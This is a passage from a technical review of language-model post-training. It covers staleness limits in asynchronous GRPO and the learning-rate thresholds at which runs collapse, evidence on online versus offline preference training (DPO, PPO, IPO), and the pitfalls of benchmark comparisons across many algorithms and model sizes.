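With tool use, the lockstep run used 2.5 times as much compute as the asynchronous run, partly because it made 300 updates rather than 220. Per update, it used about 1.8 times as much. VCPO remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old, but allowing responses more than ten updates old did not make training any faster.

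With staleness limits of 2 and 8, Lu and colleagues found little difference in final accuracy among lockstep training, plain GRPO, and several corrections for staleness, including decoupled PPO and truncation.

### When generator and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the generator and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities because they use different code for the same operations and round numbers at different points. The responses are therefore off-policy before the first update, even in lockstep training.

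The differences are tiny for a single token but accumulate. If the two programs disagree randomly by about 1% per token, the errors mostly cancel, but over 10,000 tokens the log ratio still has a standard deviation of 1. The computed probability of a whole response is therefore typically wrong by a factor of two or three. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

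Huang and colleagues list several remedies from earlier work. One is to switch from the BF16 number format to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but represents values more precisely. Another is to record which experts the generator chose and make the trainer use the same ones. Developers can also record the generator's probabilities, use them in the importance ratio, and cap or discard extreme ratios. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, excluded responses with negative advantages when the generator's and trainer's probabilities were too far apart.

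However, better numerical agreement doesn't remove staleness. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses up to 12 updates old, FP16 delayed the model's collapse but did not prevent it.

### Staleness and the learning rate

Ten updates with a small learning rate may change a policy less than one update with a large rate, so a count of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using plain GRPO without any correction for staleness. The generator received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table shows after how many updates the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

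| Updates between new weights | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the interval, so doubling the interval roughly halves it.

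Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320 but did not prevent it, so a run stopped at update 300 would have looked stable. Slightly lower rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, kept the 3-billion-parameter model stable for about 1,400 updates.

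Song and colleagues explain the first rule by how far the weights move between deliveries, which is at most proportional to the interval times the learning rate. This distance limits the error that old samples introduce into each update. If the errors keep pushing in the same direction, the policy drifts at a steady speed per unit of learning rate until the old samples no longer provide useful guidance. The experiments support the assumptions about drift in this second part of the explanation but do not establish them.

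The exact agreement in the table is also partly due to how the team measured collapse. It recorded collapse only when new weights reached the generator, so with an interval of 32 it could not record a collapse before update 32. Most settings had a single run, although three repeats with the 3-billion-parameter model at that interval gave the same times. For Qwen3-8B, tested at one interval, the time to collapse was again inversely proportional to the rate, but collapse took twice as many updates as in the Llama models.

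These results may help explain why Lu and colleagues saw no harm from plain GRPO at a staleness of 8, while other teams' runs failed at similar levels. A staleness limit that is safe at one learning rate can be unsafe at another, and stability in a short run is weak evidence that a longer run will be stable.

### Evidence from human preferences

Most of these experiments used mathematics, code or tool-use tasks and checked the results with programs. The main exceptions are Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments with summaries and a chatbot, in which a gold reward model and GPT-4o judged the responses. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, also included preference tuning and reported speed-ups of four times or more. But they replaced the usual loss with one designed for off-policy data, so their results are weak evidence of how well PPO or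 GRPO would work with old responses to open-ended prompts.

The thresholds found in mathematics training may not apply to other tasks. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs on summarization, the interval multiplied by the initial learning rate reached 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the level at which Song and colleagues' models collapsed. Noukhovitch and colleagues report poor learning at that value, but no sudden failure. Their runs were short and their summaries had at most 128 tokens, but the two set-ups differed in many other ways, and it is unclear which differences prevented a collapse.

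Failure could also be harder to notice with a learned reward model. When a program checks answers, a damaged policy's reward drops, but a learned reward model can keep giving high scores to an over-optimised policy, so a stable reward curve would not rule out harm. Staleness did not make over-optimisation worse at a given KL in Noukhovitch and colleagues' small summarisation models, but whether this holds for other models and tasks is an open question.

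The savings may also be smaller, because asynchronous systems gain most when a few responses are far longer than the rest, as in long reasoning, whereas the chatbot's answers averaged about 290 tokens, with a limit of 1,024. Scoring can become the bottleneck instead, particularly if a generative reward model has to reason about each response. If people label new comparisons during training and take several weeks, their labels could be thousands of updates behind the policy, far more than the 128 updates at which Huang and colleagues tested their correction.

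## Experiments that compare online and offline methods

Generating responses throughout training is worth the extra computation only if a policy learns more from responses it has just generated than from a fixed set of preference pairs. Comparing PPO with offline DPO cannot show whether it does, because the two methods also differ in their loss and in whether their labels come from people or a reward model.

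### Early comparisons with PPO

The first results favoured offline training. In the original DPO paper, researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO (offline) and PPO (online). GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

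PPO was probably not working well in these experiments. In another, the models continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier defined the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. No policy can earn more reward at a given KL than the exact solution to the RLHF objective, so PPO trained on the true reward must have fallen short of that solution. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's loss in this experiment to a weak reward model, which cannot be the whole explanation because PPO also lost when it had the true reward.

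Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, investigated why PPO had performed poorly on academic benchmarks. They found that normalising the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy improved PPO substantially. Large batches helped especially with code generation. With these settings, PPO outperformed DPO and the other methods they tested on tasks ranging from dialogue to code.

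They also gave an example of how DPO can go wrong. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and never writes a third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. A policy could write the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, never write the second, and still fit this label perfectly, because the DPO loss depends only on the first two. RLHF rules this policy out, because its KL penalty is infinite for any policy that writes a response the reference model never writes.

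This work reversed the ranking, but comparing PPO with DPO does not isolate the effect of online training. Fresh responses, a different loss and better tuning could each have contributed to PPO's lead.

### The same loss with different responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and varied only where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public preference datasets. The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled data, while the online policies trained on their own responses, labelled by a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same gold labels. The policies also had 770 million parameters, and the gold model evaluated the results.

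Online training gave a higher win rate at most levels of KL divergence and a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Better tuning probably doesn't explain the online advantage, because the offline results pooled many combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and training length, while the online runs used one setting taken from earlier work.

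The team then tested several other explanations, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, so only the order had changed. On most datasets, the shuffled pairs worked little better than the original offline data, but on a set of chatbot comparisons they nearly matched online training. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the previous section's finding that policies can tolerate slightly stale responses.

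Training on better responses did not help the offline policy either. Its win rate stayed low when both responses in every pair came from a fully trained online policy, even though the gold model had labelled the pairs. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where offline training starts. A policy apparently learns most from comparisons of responses that it might currently generate.

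The results were more mixed when the loss was changed to SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled pairs now did about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of rejected responses. One plausible reason is that doing so has little effect once the policy has stopped generating those responses.

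The gap between online and offline methods narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. All the policies were T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and no people judged the outputs.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers both checkable and open-ended tasks. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the response generator received new weights. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO updated the generator after every training step, and the semi-online versions did so every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The researchers also trained a policy with GRPO, using fresh responses throughout, but without its usual divisions by response length and the standard deviation of rewards.

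On mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. DPO's pairs combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
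| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500 and a little under half on NuminaMath. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on both tests. The AMC23 results are too noisy to distinguish the methods, with standard errors between 4 and 7 points.

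For open-ended requests, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B. Each DPO pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, another set of user requests:

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
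|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points. GRPO scored 4 to 8 points below online DPO on three measures and 4 points above it on the fourth. The choice of loss therefore mattered much less than whether the responses were generated during training.

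Two further experiments on the mathematics task support this conclusion. In one, the researchers paired every correct response with every incorrect one, so that DPO learned from the whole group as GRPO does. In the other, they added the DPO and GRPO losses together. Neither change made a substantial difference.

The semi-online results are useful in practice because the system can generate many responses in parallel between weight updates. But the safe interval between updates depends on the task. Updating every 100 steps worked for mathematics but was unstable for open-ended requests, where 32 steps were enough to cover all the prompts.

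The large gap on open-ended requests may partly reflect over-optimisation. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. To limit this, the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval's length correction also helps. In some DPO runs, the reference model was updated along with the generator, which let the policy drift further from its starting point. The evaluation does not compare policies at equal KL, so some of the online advantage could come from moving further rather than learning more efficiently.

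Gains on one kind of task did not carry over to the other. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3 and gave a slightly better AlpacaEval score than training on chat alone.

### A comparison with little difference

The experiments of He and colleagues are less favourable to online training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two preference datasets. The offline versions learned from the datasets' labels and the online versions from a reward model's. GPT-5.2 judged the results against the SFT model, with these win rates in per cent:

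| Loss | HH-RLHF, offline | HH-RLHF, online | UltraFeedback, offline | UltraFeedback, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 | 81.7 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| IPO | 84.5 | 83.4 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| SimPO | 83.0 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 74.0 |

Online training was slightly worse than offline training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, and slightly better on UltraFeedback, which covers a wider range of instructions. The small disadvantage on HH-RLHF depends on the evaluator, because a separate reward model scored the online version higher for all three losses.

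On HH-RLHF, DPO did better at low KL, but its win rate peaked and then fell as KL grew, while GRPO's kept rising. GRPO did not necessarily overtake DPO. In the runs used to compare compute, DPO peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%, while GRPO finished at 81.6%. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.2 points, so DPO's decline in that run is too small to distinguish from chance. DPO took 18.7 GPU-hours and GRPO took 30.6, including 12.5 for the reward model.

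He and colleagues used these results to motivate their method, Ultra-DPO, which extends the DPO loss with a reward term for the policy's own responses. Ultra-DPO reached 87.8%. Their argument depends on both DPO and RLHF having a weakness, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiments.

They also observed that policies trained online eventually ranked fewer than half of the held-out human comparisons correctly, and took this as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model. But Tang and colleagues saw accuracies below 50% in online policies whose responses the gold model rated highly, so low ranking accuracy is weak evidence of exploitation.

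Like Lanchantin and colleagues, the team found that online DPO-type methods and reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results when both used the same reward model. Two groups with different models and datasets therefore agree that the choice of loss function matters little when the responses and labels come from the same source.

### The information puzzle

It is not obvious why online training should outperform offline training when its reward model is trained on the same preference pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the labels it learned from. Sampling from the policy adds no such information, because no person judges the new responses.

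They prove that the two approaches produce the same policy under ideal conditions. This holds if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, the best policy is attainable, and both stages reach their exact optimum.

In practice, they still found a gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings offline and online. They started the reward model and the policy from the same SFT checkpoint and trained both on the same human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. GPT-4o chose the online policy's summaries more often, by about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained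 with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing, which they call a generation–verification gap. In a maze, for example, a few paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall may be enough to learn what makes a path good, but producing such a path requires the right turn at every junction. They argue that reward model training finds a relatively simple rule, and that online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. Offline DPO has to find the policy directly among a much larger set of possibilities. The labels contain the same information in both cases, but when data is limited, training a reward model first can make more effective use of it.

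The structure of a language model makes this plausible. Shi and colleagues show that the best policy has to assign a value to each possible next token t:

value(t) = β log E[exp(r / β)]

The average is over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to start a response with either of two words. The first word leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second always leads to a reward of 1. Their values are 1.43 and 1, so the best policy uses the first word about 1.5 times as often as the second. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy trained with DPO has to learn these values, which also depend on how the reference model would continue the response.

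Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on tasks chosen to lack such a gap. When summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when quality was measured by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, where judging a summary requires knowing the best answer.

Both results fit the theory, but each has another possible explanation. The first could arise because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. The second could reflect poor labels, because a reward model cannot easily predict overlap with a summary it has never seen. Better evidence for the theory is that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that summaries are easy to judge in this task.

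### Coverage and limited models

The main rival explanation is coverage, the range of responses that the preference data includes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need broader coverage than online RLHF does. RLHF samples responses from the policy, so it can penalise the policy for drifting towards responses that nobody compared. DPO controls this drift only through the responses in its dataset, as the example with three responses shows.

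Coverage probably explains part of the gap, but several results suggest that it does not explain all of it. Tang and colleagues gave the offline policy exactly the same pairs as the online one and still found a difference on most datasets. Swamy and colleagues note that adding to DPO a KL penalty on fresh samples narrows the gap but does not close it. They also found that online training on nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the win rate, although the extra prompts would have widened coverage.

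The third explanation is that the policy or the reward model may be unable to represent what it needs to learn. Shi and colleagues' earlier result was that RLHF has the advantage when only the policy is too limited, and DPO has it when only the reward model is. They also prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, can remain worse than RLHF in the first case, even with a carefully designed sampling scheme.

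Small experiments with GPT-2 were consistent with the theory. When the team gave RLHF the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they froze most of the reward model and trained the whole policy, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both models, although the theory allows either outcome in that case.

If both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO produce equally good policies, but online DPO can beat them. This advantage assumes that online DPO receives true preferences for its fresh responses, as if people had labelled them. It is not guaranteed if a reward model labels them instead.

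### Fresher responses or a better labeller

In practice, developers often compare offline DPO on a downloaded dataset with online training on a strong public reward model. That reward model may have learned from many more comparisons than the dataset contains, so any improvement from the online run could come from better labels. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which PPO beat DPO when PPO used a good reward model.

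A simple test is to have the online run's labeller relabel the offline pairs. If offline training then catches up, the labeller was responsible. If a gap remains, freshness or something related to it is the likelier cause. The main experiments with a matched loss differ in who supplied the labels:

| Experiment | Offline labels | Online labels | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | gold model | smaller model trained on the gold labels | online |
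| Swamy and colleagues | people | reward model trained on their labels | online |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | reward model or answer check | the same | online |
| He and colleagues, HH-RLHF | people | reward model | depends on the evaluator |

A better labeller cannot explain the first three results. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same labeller throughout, and in the first two experiments the offline policy learned from the more direct labels.

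The last row shows that fresh responses do not always compensate for imperfect labels. It is unclear why He and colleagues found so little benefit from fresh responses when Swamy and colleagues found a large one. One difference is that He and colleagues compared two responses per prompt, while Swamy and colleagues picked the best and worst of 25. Pairs picked this way usually have a much clearer winner, so some of the gap Swamy and colleagues measured may come from this selection rather than from freshness.

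In one of their own experiments, the original pairs already came from the SFT model, with labels from GPT-4o. A first online round, which sampled from the same SFT model and used a reward model's labels, did about as well as offline DPO. Online training helped only when it started from the policy trained with offline DPO. The freshness explanation predicts this, because the old pairs no longer represented what that policy would write.

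The missing experiment would compare policies trained on old and fresh responses, using both a weak and a strong labeller for each and choosing the pairs in the same way every time. People would need to judge the results, since an AI judge may share the labeller's preferences.

### When offline training should be enough

These results suggest that offline training works best for small adjustments, when the pairs come from the starting model and the policy stays close to it. He and colleagues found DPO ahead at low KL, and the pairs that worked best for Tang and colleagues included responses from the SFT model. For a larger change, a developer can generate new pairs periodically. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues matched the performance of fully online training while updating the response generator's weights only once every 100 steps.

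Offline training also makes sense when good labels are available only for existing responses. If specialists have compared a set of medical answers, for example, a reward model may not judge new answers well enough to be worth using. Very short responses also suit offline training, as the two-word summaries showed.

Agent tasks may involve many steps, so the expense of online reinforcement learning can determine the choice of method. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids this expense by training research agents with offline DPO. The SFT model makes several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scores them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. This follows the advice to use the model's own responses, but the theory of Swamy and colleagues predicts a larger online advantage on tasks that require long-range planning, so offline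 training could fall furthest behind on agent tasks.

A fixed dataset can also include correct answers, written by a person or a stronger model, to problems that the policy never solves. Online preference methods lack these answers because they are limited to what the policy itself produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes.

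## Comparisons across many algorithms, model sizes and compute budgets

The studies in the previous section compared a few methods closely. Others rank many algorithms at once or follow them across model sizes and training budgets. Differences in rank can be attributed to the algorithms only if everything else was the same, which is hard to arrange.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison starts every method from the same model and trains on the same data. If researchers compare a new method on a new model with a published score from an older model, they credit the method with gains that come from the better model. The starting model can affect the comparison even when all the methods share it. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics for signal processing, the gap between reinforcement learning algorithms narrowed when training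 began from an SFT checkpoint instead of a base model.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) ran a controlled comparison of GRPO and rejection sampling, training a model with each method on the same prompts, with three random seeds each. GRPO was 10.9 points more accurate. It also did better in two further comparisons, which matched the number of rollouts as well.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO, using a grid of learning rates and values of β. They rated the models in Elo points, a scale based on pairwise contests. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, which means the best model would beat the worst roughly 85% of the time. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the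 model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets in these experiments. An author who tunes a new method carefully but runs DPO with settings copied from another paper could therefore measure a large gap that comes from tuning rather than from the loss.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods under the same conditions. It added a separate SFT stage and a β parameter to ORPO, which normally has neither, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. Many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported disappeared, and the variants did about as well as DPO or worse. The main remaining difference was between losses that compare the two responses in a pair, as DPO does, and losses that raise the likelihood of the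 chosen response and lower that of the rejected one independently.

Trying more settings also raises the best score by chance. Suppose the settings make no difference, but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of nine runs will be about 3 points above average. A paper that reports the best of nine runs for a new method and a single run for the baseline will, on average, show an improvement of about 3 points even if the methods are identical.

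The same problem arises with random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested a modified version of GRPO on AIME problems. With the seed used for the main experiment, the modified version beat GRPO by 1 point when the model had one attempt per problem. With two other seeds, it was 0.1 and 0.5 points behind. Its lead in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was more consistent, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

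Seed noise varies a lot between set-ups. In coding experiments for *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter model. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed across three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model affected the results more than any change to the data or recipe did. Evaluation also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. Averaging over many attempts reduces this evaluation noise, but not the differences between training runs.

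### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,500 training runs covering 17 algorithms, although its results table lists 18. The runs used 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open model, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and responding in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. A learned reward model scored the responses in both tasks. For summaries, the team also tried a rule-based reward that favoured word overlap with a reference summary and penalised length.

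Each algorithm had a grid of 27 settings, made up of three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. The team consulted the methods' original authors about what to include. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best version of each policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates for policies trained with the learned reward model:

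| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| SFT on the best of n | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

The results support Ahmadian and colleagues' argument for using simple policy gradients instead of PPO. The ranking of the top algorithms is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points and the judge was only about 70% accurate. On dialogue, IPO was no better than the SFT model, although Spangher and colleagues describe it as one of the consistently best algorithms.

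Giving each algorithm the same number of runs does not guarantee that all are tuned equally well. PPO has more settings than REINFORCE, and the third one in its grid was the sampling temperature. The grid left out batch size and advantage normalisation, which Xu and colleagues had found important for PPO. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline all did best at the lowest learning rate on the grid, so a lower one might have worked better.

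The DPO in this study also collected new pairs during training. Its tie with REINFORCE fits the evidence that the loss matters little when the responses come from the same source, but the study doesn't show how offline DPO would have ranked. Spangher and colleagues also warn that some policies earned high rewards for repetitive text. One policy, asked to summarise a post about a relationship, repeated the fragment "increa".

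### A ranking that reverses with size

With only one model size, Spangher and colleagues could not test whether their ranking holds for larger models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The study took about 240 runs, all in one codebase called OXRL. The training prompts came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and DPO and its variants used synthetic pairs made from the models' own answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for the algorithms that trained normally:

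| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT falls from the best offline method at 1.5 billion to the worst at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict results for larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but this probably didn't cause the reversal, because LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters.

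A more serious problem is that an answer counts as correct in these scores only if it appears in a prescribed form. Li also reports a more lenient check, which extracts the number wherever it appears. Under that check, the 7-billion-parameter results are 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO, 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT. SimPO falls from first to fourth of five, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks by half.

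Format also explains the dip at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scores 10.7% under the strict check and 62.9% under the lenient one. SFT raised this model's strict score but cut its lenient score to 44.3%.

SimPO's settings may also have contributed to its low scores at the smaller sizes. Li says that each variant used its published default settings and gives SimPO β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. *Pre-DPO* (2025), following earlier SimPO experiments, searched for β between 2.0 and 2.5. In SimPO's loss, the chosen response's average log probability per token has to exceed the rejected one's by γ/β before the margin becomes positive. With γ = 0.5, this gap is 0.25 at β = 2 but 5 at β = 0.1, so the tokens of the chosen response have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as those of the rejected one. This could well damage a small model, although it doesn't explain why the same setting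 worked at 7 billion parameters.

GRPO had the highest score at 1.5 billion parameters, but Li did not run it at the two larger sizes, so it is unknown whether it would keep its lead there. A GRPO run also used about 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO, which is enough compute to try DPO with eight different settings.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.54 apart on MATH and 0.47 apart on three general benchmarks. Li takes this as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The gap on MATH is smaller than the standard error of a single MATH score, which is about 0.6, so the new ranking there is uninformative. The advantage gained on easy problems did not transfer to hard ones. Finding out whether the algorithms differ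 on competition problems would require training on them.

### Twenty variants of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five seeds for each. Comparing each variant with DPO takes 19 tests. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0026.

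| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO and that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 point, while model size changes them by about 50.

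With five seeds and a standard deviation of about 2 points, as DPO had, the corrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 7 points or larger, not 1 point as Li states. After the correction, the confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with either no gain or a large one. Missing the threshold therefore doesn't show that a variant performs the same as DPO.

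The figure seems to come from DPO, IPO and KTO, which were 1.2 points apart in Li's original runs at this size. But a software error fixed the order of the data in those runs, so changing the seed had no effect, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. After Li corrected the error and repeated the runs, the three methods were 3.2 points apart. At 7 billion parameters, the repeated runs of DPO, SFT and SimPO were also identical, so each method's result is in effect from a single run.

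The 20-variant experiment also has an unexplained inconsistency. Li reports that 12 variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, apparently because of the same error. Identical training should produce identical answers, yet accuracy varied between seeds for every variant. The p-values deserve caution until the source of that variation is known. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, which tuned every method, is better evidence that most variants improve little on DPO.

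### Ceilings and speed

A comparison at one compute budget can mislead in the same way as a comparison at one model size. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning to find out how results change with compute. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

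R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid and B together describe the method's efficiency.

A method can lead early and still level off at a lower pass rate than another. The table applies the curve to two of the published fits, which have different maximum response lengths, using an assumed starting pass rate of 0.35 for both.

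| GPU-hours | Limit of 14,000 tokens (A = 0.610, C_mid = 2,542, B = 1.92) | Limit of 32,000 tokens (A = 0.645, C_mid = 11,272, B = 1.89) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The longer limit overtook the shorter one at about 31,000 GPU-hours. At 5,000 it was still far behind, so a researcher with that budget would have rejected it. Larger batches also made slower progress at first but had a higher ceiling.

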